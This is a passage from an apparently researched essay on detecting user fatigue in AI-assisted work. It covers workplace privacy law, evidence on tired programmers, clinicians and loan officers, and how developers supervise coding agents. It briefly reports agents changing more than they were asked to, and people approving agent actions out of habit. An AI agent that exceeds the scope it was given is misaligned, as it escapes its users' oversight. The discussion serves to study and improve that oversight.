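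Both companies would probably accept an assistant that mentions a risk once and then does what the user asks. Neither passage specifies how sure the model should be before it remarks on someone's tiredness, which is the guidance designers most need. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. Models also don't fully follow these documents. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Claude's advice to go to bed at 8:30 in the morning is hard to reconcile with a wish to avoid paternalism.

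### When a manager can see the score

People may accept a private remark about their tiredness but object strongly if their manager hears it. In a similar case in the new Model Spec, a user has told GPT that she is pregnant, and GPT must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. KIberblick adds that GPT should keep what users have said separate from what it has inferred about them. A guess about fatigue needs at least as much protection as a stated fact, because it is private and may also be false. If the developer asks for a status report, the assistant should not mention signs of fatigue in last night's work.

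A wellbeing signal can become a performance record without anyone intending it. Suppose a company turns on a fatigue detector to offer people breaks. To show whether the breaks are working, the vendor adds a chart for each team, and then one for each person. A manager choosing someone to lead a demanding project then remembers that one candidate's chart shows fatigue most evenings. Webex already lets supervisors see how many of its automated breaks each worker took.

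Once staff suspect that their employer can see the fatigue data, they have good reasons to hide their fatigue. They can do late work on a personal laptop, stop writing "I'm tired", or pad their messages. The assistant then becomes less able to detect fatigue, and the people who most need a break have the strongest reason to avoid detection.

The record would also mislead the manager. In the earlier example, the detector checked each person 16 times a day, or 320 times in a month of 20 working days. An employee who is never tired would get about 32 false alarms. One who is tired at a tenth of the checks would get about 44 alarms from the stronger detector. A third employee, who is never tired but whose normal typing scores a standard deviation closer to "tired", would get about 125. A manager looking at the chart would see little difference between the first two employees and would think the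 third was exhausted.

Even an accurate record of fatigue would reveal too much to an employer. A month of scores, unlike a single evening's, can show that someone has a new baby, a second job or the start of an illness.

Processing fatigue signals on the user's own device helps keep the fatigue score private, because the score never reaches a server where an employer could ask for it. This protection is much weaker if the employer owns and manages the device, and it covers only the score. Companies often have good reasons to log who approved which change and when, and anyone with that log can work out how long a person worked and how quickly they clicked. A promise to keep the fatigue score private must therefore also rule out recalculating it from other records.

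The detector can maintain a personal baseline, which takes weeks of sessions to build, without keeping the timings from those sessions. For each measure, it can store the number of sessions so far and the measure's average and spread across them, update these after every session, and delete the timings. A thief or a manager who got hold of these numbers would learn how the developer usually types, but not how they typed in a particular session.

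Employers can sometimes work out an individual's score even when they see only team averages. If a team of five averages 0.50, and the remaining four average 0.40 after one person goes on leave, the absent person's score was 0.90, assuming the others' scores stayed the same. Teams have to be large, or reports infrequent, for averages to conceal individual scores.

Anthropic's usage dashboard for people on Claude's individual plans is an example of a stricter policy. Anthropic promises that the information in it "stay[s] there" and is used for nothing else, and the dashboard leaves out conversations connected to health tools. But an employer that builds its own product on Claude is what Askell and colleagues call an operator. They want Claude to follow an operator's instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, with less benefit of the doubt the more harmful the instructions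 could be. Preventing accidents is a plausible reason to ask which staff seem tired, so workers need protection that doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

### European law

Since February 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban mostly does not cover fatigue detection. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behavior. Recital 18, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes physical states "such as pain or fatigue" from this definition, including systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

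A pilot's closing eyes are plainly a physical matter. The recital less clearly covers a developer's state after ten hours of coding, which may include boredom and annoyance. A detector that reports frustration infers an emotion, even if the vendor calls its output a fatigue score.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, treat typing rhythm as biometric data but not the content of a written text. The ban would therefore cover an employer's tool that infers frustration from keystrokes, but not one that infers it from the wording of messages. Under the guidelines, the safety exception is narrow and doesn't cover general monitoring of stress or systems meant to detect burnout at work. Whether the ban covers a score like the one in Webex would depend largely on whether the software analyzes the sound of a worker's voice or only the words.

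A system that is not banned can still count as high-risk under the Act. That category includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior, or to allocate tasks based on their behavior or personal traits. A private break reminder probably isn't high-risk, but using its fatigue score in a promotion review would make the system high-risk. Employers would then have to arrange human oversight, keep logs, and inform workers and their representatives before using it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so an employer needs to confirm the date now in force. The proposal did not weaken the ban on inferring emotions.

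The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies, forbids the use of health data without a specific exception, such as explicit consent or a duty under employment law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if they reveal the sensitive fact only indirectly. Months of scores that point to a sleep disorder are therefore very likely health data, though a single note that someone seemed tired may not be.

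Employers can rarely rely on consent to collect fatigue data from their staff. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and European data protection authorities doubt that most employees can give it freely, because refusing may harm their standing with their employer. A developer who turns on a reminder in their own account chooses more freely than one who signs a monitoring clause on the first day of a job. The regulation also limits companies to using personal data for the purpose they collected it for, and requires them to delete it when it is no longer needed for that purpose. An employer that collects fatigue scores to offer breaks would find it very hard to justify using them in an appraisal a year later.

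### American law

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on workplace monitoring, and state laws are mostly about notice. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers that monitor electronic communications to tell their staff. Employers that have given notice can generally monitor, and these laws give workers no right to refuse.

Illinois has stricter rules for cameras. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and this requirement could cover a webcam that maps the eyes to detect drowsiness. The Act's list of biometric identifiers doesn't include typing rhythm. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have also had to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal.

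California's privacy law lets employees of larger businesses see the personal data their employer holds about them and, with exceptions, have it deleted. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require these employers to give notice before using software to make significant decisions about workers and, in many cases, to let workers opt out. Employers already using such software have until January 2027 to comply. The rules apply only where the software replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making, so they probably wouldn't cover a manager who looks at a fatigue chart, says nothing and picks someone else for the project. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people.

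An American developer who wants a fatigue feature is therefore safest using one that runs under their own account on their own machine, because the employer then has no fatigue score to request.

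## Software development

The main studies of tired programmers predate AI coding agents, when people wrote the code themselves. These studies give fair evidence that a night without sleep leads to worse programs, but much weaker evidence about the effects of working late.

### Tired programmers before AI agents

In *Need for Sleep* (2018), Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues gave 45 computer science students 90 minutes to write a program that turns English into Pig Latin. Twenty-three of the students had agreed to stay up the night before. On average, the rested students' programs passed 28.6% of 13 hidden checks, while the sleepless students' programs passed 14.4%.

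The second figure leaves out eight students who said they had stayed up but did better than their rested baseline on at least one vigilance-test measure. Including them hardly changes it (15.1%). A bigger problem is that the students chose for themselves whether to lose a night's sleep, although the two groups had similar grades. The software recognized no development activity from six of the sleepless students and one rested student, so part of the gap may come from people who barely started. The sleepless group was less active overall and strayed more from the method it had learned, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

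The students wrote code but didn't have to evaluate anyone else's. They had also been awake for about 21 hours on average, roughly twice as long as a developer who got up at 7 a.m. and is still working at 6 p.m.

Other researchers have looked for fatigue in the records of real projects. In *Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*, Eyolfson, Tan and Lam searched three open-source projects for commits (time-stamped, saved changes to a program's code) with "fix" in their description. They then traced the repaired lines back to the commits that had introduced them and counted those earlier commits as buggy.

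| Project | Buggy, 8 a.m. to noon | Buggy, all hours | Buggy, midnight to 4 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 22.6% | 25.6% | 29.4% |
| PostgreSQL | 19.8% | 24.3% | 26.5% |
| Xorg server | 18.0% | 20.3% | 24.1% |

Eyolfson and colleagues suggest that programming tools could warn people about late-night commits. Based on the Linux figures, about 71% of those warnings would flag commits that nobody later fixed, compared with 74% if the tool flagged commits at random.

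They also stress that they found a correlation, not a cause. A time stamp shows when someone saved the change, which may be hours after they wrote it, and in PostgreSQL the person who commits a change is usually not its author. It also doesn't show how long anyone had been awake. People may also do different work at night, and harder work could produce more bugs at any hour. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) found no practical difference in size between commits made in and out of office hours, but it cites earlier research in which night work was more technical.

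### From writing code to supervising agents

A coding agent takes a task, edits files, runs commands and returns a finished change. The developer decides what to hand over, approves or refuses commands, and reviews the result, sometimes for several agents at once. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) describes developers who leave an agent coding while they sit in meetings, or run several agents on different machines. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), researchers talked to 14 developers who work this way and found that keeping track of the agents was already a burden. The researchers' dashboard made the agents easier to coordinate but did not by itself make their work easier to check.

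Supervising AI agents can be tiring even when the agents save work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents. While 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, and half reported both. The task they most often rated as demanding was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. One respondent said the move from writing to reviewing "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

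Boston Consulting Group calls the worst mental strain from working with AI "AI brain fry". Its survey of 1,488 full-time American workers found 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload among those whose AI tools needed close oversight, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that 18% of workers in software engineering had experienced brain fry. UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it’s affecting your business* reports that people with brain fry made 39% more major errors than people without it.

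These figures can't show that supervising AI caused the fatigue or the errors. The consultancy defined brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI too much, so respondents had to diagnose the cause themselves. *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that the question was whether they had ever experienced it, so a single episode would count. People in demanding jobs may also oversee more AI and make more mistakes.

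In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 51% of technical staff who used agents said that agents lowered their mental load, while 31% said that agents raised it. A designer therefore can't assume that ten hours of work with an agent are more tiring than ten hours without one.

Some evidence suggests that working days have grown longer. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Activity outside office hours rose from 7% to 11% of recorded events. The daily span of activity rose from 4.7 to 5.6 hours, though the researchers say this overstates the extra time worked. Additional working days explained at most a fifth of the rise in output. The output target, rather than the AI tools, may have caused the longer hours.

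Rogelberg also describes an eight-month study of a 200-person American technology firm, which found that AI intensified work and weakened the boundary between work and free time. But the shift toward night and weekend work began before AI agents. Karyotakis and Talos (2025), in *TGIF*, found a small, steady rise in commits at those times over the past decade in 4,549 code repositories.

### What a quick approval shows

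Three approvals in a row are very weak evidence of fatigue, because Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. If each decision were independent, users would approve three prompts in a row 91% of the time. If tired developers approved 99% of prompts, three approvals would raise the chance that a developer is tired from 10% to 10.6%. Approval speed might add some evidence, but none of the studies below compared approval times with a measure of fatigue.

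Even among developers in Wu's survey who closely reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing the risks didn't seem to prevent this. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who had not.

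The way users supervise coding agents also changes with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports from Anthropic's usage data that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) interprets this as growing trust, but notes that some users may be changing a default setting they never liked. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less attention.

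*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to tell trust from habit. It studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting approval) from AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely, so they interpret the drop in comments as a sign of habit.

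That argument has two weaknesses. Even a reviewer who reads every line finds less to comment on when the code is better, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. The change also took place over months, so it is poor evidence of what happens within a single day.

Figures on how programmers use AI at different times of day predate coding agents. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) found that programmers accepted 21.2% of an autocomplete tool's suggestions during weekday office hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. The higher rate at night seems to reflect who is working and on what, rather than tired programmers checking suggestions less carefully, because people who normally kept office hours accepted fewer suggestions when they worked outside them.

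None of these studies separates fatigue from trust or habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. A third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 42% sometimes cut short their review of the agent's reasoning "because of time, fatigue, or information overload", an answer that combines three causes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked less when the stakes were low, time was short, the task bored them or they had confidence in the AI, and no single behavior reliably indicated poor oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether users disagree with an agent less often as they tire. That would require measuring tiredness separately from the number of prompts the user has already seen, since both increase during a session.

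Approval prompts are also becoming rarer, which leaves less evidence of fatigue to detect. Since August 2026, the automatic classifier described earlier has by default replaced most approval prompts in new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. These approvals matter most, but there may be too few in a day to show a trend.

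### The database change at six in the evening

The developer in the opening example has been active for ten hours, has approved three changes within seconds, and now asks the assistant to delete a column from the live database. To judge how long the developer has worked, the assistant should count only the hours they spent giving instructions or reviewing, because an agent can keep running while its user is at lunch.

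1. It finishes the reversible work. It writes the deletion script, tries it on a copy of the database, makes a backup and checks that the backup restores. It also searches the company's code for programs that read the column, but doesn't show the result yet.
2. It states the one step that is hard to undo, and the way back: "This deletes the column from the live database. Restoring it takes about 40 minutes and loses anything written to it since the 6:05 backup."
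3. It asks what the developer expects to happen, and in particular how many programs still read the column. The developer answers "none". The assistant then shows that the search found two.
4. It offers to hold the deletion until morning, and saves the script, the search result and the reasons for the change.

The second step addresses a common complaint about approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found 31 in which the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be undone.

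The assistant should take the first three steps at any hour. Only the fourth depends on how long the developer has worked. Most developers would probably accept the first three, since 65% of Wu's respondents wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

Whether to accept the offer depends on what waiting costs. Let *t* be the chance of a serious mistake if the developer acts now, *r* the chance after a night's sleep, *L* the hours lost to such a mistake and *W* the hours lost by waiting. Waiting pays when

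(*t* − *r*)·*L* > *W*

Suppose that a tired developer gets such a change wrong 10% of the time and a rested one 4%, and that a mistake sets the work back eight hours. Waiting until morning then saves a tired developer 0.06 × 8 hours, or about 29 minutes on average. If resuming the work takes ten minutes, waiting is worthwhile for a tired developer but wastes ten minutes for an alert one. It saves time on average only if the chance that the developer is tired exceeds 10/29, or about 35%. The stronger detector from the earlier example reached 34%. Developers usually have better information than that about how they slept and how the day has gone, so the assistant should leave the choice to them.

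A better reason to wait in this case is that two programs would break. Once someone has updated them, the developer could rename the column during working hours, when people are around to notice a failure, and delete it a week later. Renaming is easy to reverse, so a mistake made while tired would do less damage.

### An outage at 2 a.m.

A fatigue detector that relies on the hour, short messages and quick approvals could mistake urgency for fatigue. Suppose a company's main database fails at 2 a.m. and its shop stops taking orders. The night-shift engineer slept until four in the afternoon and is wide awake, but writes in fragments and approves each command within a second or two because the company loses sales every minute. The detector would probably flag this engineer more confidently than it would flag a tired developer.

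The assistant follows the same steps, but faster. It does the reversible work first, collecting the error logs and preparing a switch to a standby copy of the database. It then warns that the switch is the one step that is hard to undo, because the shop will lose any orders the standby never received. It asks how many orders the engineer expects to lose. The engineer says half a minute's worth, but the logs show that the standby stopped copying at 1:10. The engineer wasn't tired, but the question still saved 50 minutes of orders and took only a few seconds.

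Here the assistant should not offer to wait until morning. For an alert engineer, *t* equals *r*, so waiting gains nothing. For an exhausted engineer with the same error rates as before, waiting until 8 a.m. would save 29 minutes on average but lose six hours of trade. Waiting would be worthwhile only if a mistake would lose more than 100 hours, which might be true if the step could destroy the only copy of the company's records. In that case, the assistant should suggest waking a second engineer and continue the safe work until that person answers.

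### Leaving the agent to work overnight

Agents can now continue a developer's work overnight, which lowers *W*, so the developer loses less by resting. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro already runs research agents through the night and reviews their finished pull requests in the morning. In the database example, the agent could update the two programs that still read the column, test them against the copy and have both changes ready by nine the next morning.

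An agent working overnight needs firm limits because nobody will be watching it. In Wu's survey, 51% of respondents had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others as well. The agent should therefore work in a separate copy with no access to the live system. It should also avoid writing code that depends on the decision it is holding for the developer. If it spends the night writing code that assumes the column is gone, the developer will find it much harder to reject the deletion in the morning.

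The developer also has to review whatever the agent produces. If it finishes 12 changes overnight and each takes 15 minutes to check, the developer starts the morning with three hours of review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled as AI use spread, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that were later reversed stayed flat, so the lighter review did no visible harm, though people reverse only the mistakes they notice.

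Before the developer leaves, the assistant should agree with them on how much to prepare, perhaps only the two program updates that the deletion depends on. In the morning it should bring up those updates and the held deletion first, because a developer who reaches the deletion after three hours of reviewing may judge it no better than they would have the night before.

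## Medicine and finance

Hospitals and banks employ people who make risky decisions late in long working days, and both keep time-stamped records of those decisions. Medical researchers have also tested shorter hours in large randomized trials, which are the best available evidence on whether acting against fatigue protects anyone.

### Prescribing over the working day

Antibiotics don't treat colds, but prescribing them is often quicker than explaining why they won't help. Linder and colleagues (2014) therefore checked whether clinicians prescribe them more often as a session goes on. Modest (2015), in *Primary Care Corner with Geoffrey Modest MD*, summarizes their results from 21,867 visits to 204 clinicians in Boston. For infections that never call for antibiotics, such as flu, clinicians prescribed them at about 26% of visits at 8 a.m., 33% at 11 a.m., 31% at 1 p.m. and 34% at 4 p.m.

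The midday dip suggests that a lunch break helped a little. But even if a detector and a well-timed break removed the whole rise, 26% of these patients would still get a useless drug, and that matters more to a designer than the rise does. A prompt shown at every visit would do as much good at 4 p.m. if it prevented just under a quarter of the unnecessary prescriptions, and it would also work at 8 a.m.

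In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) tested a more demanding prediction on 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian family doctors. They expected tired doctors to prescribe more of the drugs patients ask for (antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepine sedatives) and less of the preventive drugs that take some explaining (statins for cholesterol, and osteoporosis medication).

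Prescribing changed as predicted for three of the five drug types. As a doctor saw 15 more patients, roughly an average day's work, the odds of prescribing an antibiotic rose by 8.7%. The odds fell by a little over a fifth for statins and by a quarter for osteoporosis drugs. These three results also held in older data from 2000 to 2003. Opioid prescribing did not change, and benzodiazepine prescribing fell slightly in the newer data only. Maier and colleagues suggest that opioid prescribing did not rise because Australia has strict rules on opioids, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

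The antibiotic effect is also smaller than it sounds. At the average prescribing rate, 8.7% higher odds would raise antibiotic prescribing from 12.1% of consultations to 13.0%.

The same pattern could arise without fatigue, because someone who calls with a sore throat may get a slot late the same day, while a routine checkup that leads to a statin may have been booked weeks ahead. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of which appointments patients had booked ahead. The timing is also odd for a fatigue effect, because antibiotic prescribing rose most between the first five patients of the day and the next five, when few doctors would be tired.

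*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a much larger dataset of about two million visits to 317 doctors in Israeli military clinics. It did not find the antibiotic effect.

| Decision | Visits at 8 a.m. | Visits at 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Sick leave | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Exemption from some duties | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Referral to an emergency department | 2.3% | 3.0% |
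| Antibiotics for a respiratory infection | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| X-ray for low back pain | 1.6% | 1.4% |

Gutman and colleagues attribute the first three changes to decision fatigue. They argue that a tired military doctor defaults to refusing sick leave because that suits the army. If sick leave had risen instead, they could have said that tired doctors give soldiers what they ask for, so the theory is hard to refute with data like these. Explanations other than fatigue also fit the data. A soldier too ill to work is likely to come in the morning, and by four in the afternoon the clinic is about to close, so a doctor worried about a patient has to send them elsewhere.

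Fatigue might instead build up over a run of working days. *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine* (Kruer, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) followed 43 doctors on the wards of two American hospitals for 1,306 working days. It tracked events that might reflect poor decisions, such as prescribing two drugs that work against each other or letting a patient's blood sugar fall too low. The odds of such an event rose by only 2% with each further day worked, with an interval from 4% lower to 9% higher. This result is a further reason to doubt the model for detecting fatigue in doctors' notes, which used days worked as its label.

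Each additional patient raised the odds of an event by 10.7%, and Kruer and colleagues warn that heavy workloads may threaten the quality of care. However, they recorded only whether a day had any event, and a doctor with more patients has more chances of one. Events occurred on 23% of days, and the typical doctor had 13 patients. If every patient carried the same small risk, a fourteenth would raise the odds of an event that day by about 9%. The result is therefore little evidence that busier doctors made worse decisions about each patient.

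### What happened when hospitals limited hours

Since 2003, American hospitals have limited the working hours of residents (doctors in specialist training). A 2011 reform cut the maximum shift for first-year residents to 16 hours. Two large trials then tested the effects of relaxing these limits.

The FIRST trial randomly assigned 117 surgery programs to keep the standard rules or to drop the limits on shift length and on time off between shifts. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% died or had a serious complication within 30 days under the flexible rules, compared with 9.0% under the standard ones.

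The iCOMPARE trial did the same with 63 internal-medicine programs. Deaths within 30 days went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programs and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the flexible rules if they were unlikely to add more than one percentage point to mortality. The upper limit of their estimate was 0.93 points, so the flexible rules met that standard. The trial ruled out a large harm, but it could not rule out about nine extra deaths per 1,000 patients, which most people would care about.

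Both trials compared sets of rules rather than tired and rested doctors, and the rules may hardly have changed how much anyone slept. According to Penn Medicine, interns in iCOMPARE averaged around seven hours of sleep a day, and those with longer shifts slept no less.

Shorter shifts also mean that doctors hand patients over more often, and the next doctor may not know something important. In FIRST, 13.2% of residents under the standard rules reported leaving during an operation, compared with 7.0% under the flexible ones. Residents under the standard rules were also more likely to report handing over patients with unresolved problems (46.3% vs. 32.0%).

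A third trial went further and abolished 24-hour shifts in six pediatric intensive care units, but errors increased. Northwestern University's *Shortened Resident Shifts Didn’t Decrease Errors* (2020) reports 97.1 serious errors by residents per 1,000 patient-days with shifts of up to 16 hours and 79 with shifts of 24 to 28 hours. Each unit tried both schedules, so differences between hospitals can't explain the increase.

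Workload probably explains the difference in error rates between schedules in a randomized trial of shorter shifts. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* reports that the units where residents already had the most patients did worst on the new schedule. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, a French guideline on staffing, notes that the difference disappeared after adjustment for the number of patients per doctor. In an earlier trial at the Brigham that kept workload constant, residents without 24-hour shifts made 36% fewer errors. That trial is the best evidence in medicine that relieving fatigue protects patients, though it comes from a single hospital.

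*The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies. In the pooled studies of shifts of 16 hours or less, shorter shifts were associated with 16% lower odds of death. The randomized trials showed no benefit. Most of the other studies compared the years before and after a reform, and medicine improves over time regardless of doctors' hours. Among studies of any shift limit, the link with mortality outside surgery disappeared when Daitch and colleagues excluded those that spanned more than five years.

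The evidence of benefits to the residents themselves looks stronger. Daitch and colleagues describe a study in which the 2011 limits were associated with 24% fewer car crashes and over 40% fewer injuries from needles and other sharp instruments.

Much stronger measures than a fatigue detector therefore have a weak record. If sending residents home after 16 hours doesn't clearly save patients, a message on a screen probably won't either. Supporters of detection reasonably reply that a limit on hours removes alert doctors along with exhausted ones and causes a handover each time. A detector that flagged only impaired doctors would avoid most of those handovers. But it would have to be far more accurate than the ones described so far, and the hospital would still need someone to take over from the doctors it flagged.

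### Reading mammograms in reverse

In England, two specialists independently examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer. They usually work through a batch in the same order. If their attention fades during a batch, both will be least attentive to the same women's X-rays.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a remedy that costs almost nothing. At 46 screening centers, software randomly chose whether two readers viewed each batch of mammograms in the same order or in opposite orders. With opposite orders, one reader would start with the mammograms that a tiring colleague read last. Among nearly 1.2 million women, readers found cancer in 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order.

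A typical batch had only 35 cases, which takes about 40 minutes at the average reading speed, so attention may not have had time to fade. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson et al., 2024) used the same trial's data to examine stretches of up to 200 cases without a 20-minute break. The readers' cancer detection rate still didn't fall. They called back fewer women for further tests, 3.24% at the 200th case compared with 4.66% at the start, and nearly all of this drop was among healthy women.

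Meanwhile, the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. An assistant that treated faster decisions as a sign of fatigue would have flagged these readers even though they were raising fewer false alarms without missing more cancers. A break reminder could have done harm, because the readers called back more women again after a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that readers should choose the length of their own sessions.

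In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, readers raised 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases of a session, but they also found 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000. Readers in both countries seem to have become less willing to call women back as they went on, and in Norway this slightly reduced the number of cancers found.

The English readers also controlled their own pace and breaks, so many may have stopped when they felt tired. Radiologists who can't stop appear to do worse. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten residents working more than ten hours at a stretch. Supervisors found major discrepancies in 2% of the reports from the last two hours of a shift and 1% of earlier reports. The residents may have faced harder cases at the end of a shift, but their long shifts are closer to the developer's situation than an hour or two of screening is.

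### An assistant on a night shift

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an assistant that drafts notes and prepares orders. At four in the morning, a resident 20 hours into a shift asks it to order an antibiotic for a patient with a suspected blood infection.

The assistant should compare every order with the patient's recorded allergies, and every dose with the patient's weight and kidney function. Hospital software already does much of this, but clinicians override most of its warnings. An assistant that can read the notes could make the warnings more useful. If a nurse wrote two years ago that penicillin gave the patient a rash and swollen lips, but nobody added this to the allergy list, the assistant can quote the nurse's sentence and its date, so that the resident can judge the warning in five seconds.

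The assistant uses the typing check described earlier to catch orders for the wrong patient. It asks the user to type the patient's initials and age before it shows those details.

Notes need a different safeguard, because a tired doctor may leave gaps that a language model can easily fill with stock phrases. If the doctor never listened to the patient's chest, the draft must not say that the lungs are clear. The assistant should leave that line blank and mark it as missing, which may also remind the doctor to go back and listen.

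A second clinician should check a few types of order at any hour. The hospital would choose these by how much harm an error could do, and they might include concentrated potassium, chemotherapy and opioids for small children. The second clinician, often the pharmacist on call, should see the patient's weight and test results before the resident's dose, so that they can work out the dose independently. The resident should also be able to request a check of any other order without giving a reason, since a doctor who knows they are struggling can judge when to ask for one better than a detector can.

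None of this requires the assistant to guess who is tired. Only ending the session would, and on a ward that could injure someone. The patient with the blood infection needs the antibiotic soon. If the assistant refuses to prepare the order, the resident will either lose time or phone in the order without the allergy check.

Replacing a tired doctor with a rested one may not help either. *Does our sleep debt affect patients' safety?* describes a New York study in which complications were more common when another resident covered for the patient's usual one, who was tired but knew the patient. The study did not assign doctors at random, so other differences between the usual resident's shifts and the covered ones may have contributed.

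The rule for postponing the database change relied on comparing a tired developer with the same person after a night's sleep. On a ward at 4 a.m., the tired resident has to be compared with the doctor who would take over. If the resident gets 2% of such orders wrong and a covering doctor who has never met the patient gets 3% wrong, the handover increases errors even if it takes no time.

Sending a tired doctor to rest also adds to other people's work. If three residents have ten patients each and one goes to bed, the other two have fifteen each. In the pediatric intensive care trial, a smaller increase in workload may have been enough to cancel out the benefit of shorter shifts.

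The assistant can still use the roster, which shows how long the resident has been on duty more reliably than any typing pattern. It can hold non-urgent questions until the day team arrives, and start the handover list at five so that the resident isn't writing it from memory at seven. When the shift ends, it can offer to book a taxi. This is worth offering to everyone who has worked all night, because the danger of driving home afterwards is well established and taking a taxi doesn't affect patient care.

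### Analysts and loan officers

The largest study of decision fatigue in finance concerns analysts who predict companies' earnings. In *Decision fatigue and heuristic analyst forecasts* (2019), Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate as they issued more of them in a day. Analysts also moved closer to the consensus, repeated their own earlier figures more often, and gave more round numbers. Choudhury and Saravanan put the sample at 605,835 forecasts.

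These results fit the idea that people take shortcuts as they tire, but the order of the forecasts wasn't random. Choudhury and Saravanan note that analysts issue forecasts for important firms earlier in the day, and they interpret this as a way to avoid decision fatigue. But analysts may just research those firms more thoroughly and leave the rest for later. A rounded, borrowed number for a minor company could be a sensible use of time. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but they can't remove it when people choose their own order. The time stamps also record only when analysts issued their forecasts, and they may have done the thinking the day before.

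Hirshleifer and colleagues found that share prices reacted less to the later forecasts, so investors already seem to discount them. An investor can do this deliberately just by counting an analyst's forecasts that day, without anyone monitoring the analyst.

In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (2021), Baer and Schnall studied 26,501 loan applications at a large bank. Credit officers approved fewer of them around midday than early or late in the working day. Baer and Schnall estimated that the bank would have collected $509,023 more in the month studied, or about $19 per application, if officers had approved loans at the early-morning rate all day.

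The recovery late in the day is hard to explain by fatigue alone, which should leave officers at their worst in the evening. Lunch may have revived them, but the mix of applications may also have changed over the day. Such a change would also affect the $509,023 estimate, which is based on the assumption that the loans officers turned down at midday were as good as the ones they approved at nine.

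If the effect is real, tired loan officers become too cautious. Choudhury and Saravanan cite research in which mentally fatigued people often preferred low-risk, low-return choices. A detector designed to catch reckless decisions would then miss the main cost of fatigue, which is the good loans that officers turn down.

### Junior bankers' hours

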